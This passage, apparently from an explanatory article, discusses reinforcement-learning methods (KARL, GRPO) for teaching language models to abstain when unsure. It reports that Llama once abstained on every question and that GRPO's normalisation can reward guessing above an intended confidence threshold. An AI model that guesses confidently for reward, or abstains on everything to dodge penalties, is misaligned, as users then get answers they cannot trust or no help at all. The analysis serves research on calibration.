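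Much of the gain seems to come from practice in answering before learning when to abstain, and the knowledge-dependent reward may not have contributed at all. In the first of its two stages, KARL trains on half of the data with an ordinary reward for correct answers only. Without that stage, Llama scored 22.0, slightly below the 23.4 it reached with the fixed score.

Gao and colleagues explain why a model might need practice at answering. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and the fixed score favours abstaining in all of them. In one setting, Llama soon abstained on every question, so GRPO had no score differences to learn from. Abstaining may have been the best choice for the model at that stage, but it kept the model from finding answers it could have given with practice. The opposite failure occurred when Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct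 answers in the first stage. The model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also distort a fixed score. In groups of two, a wrong answer has the same effect whether the penalty is one point or nine, so training favors guessing whenever the model is more than 50 percent confident, whatever threshold the trainer intended. Larger groups preserve more of the difference between penalties.

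All of this requires someone to check the answers, and a judge that can't verify them will give the wrong score. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) lists six recent reinforcement-learning methods for abstention, including *TruthRL*. All six apply to tasks where a premise is objectively missing or the answer can be checked, and none covers judgements without a formal answer. Long answers are hard to score even when every fact is checkable. A biography may contain thirty true statements and one false date, and with only three possible scores, the whole text would count as wrong.
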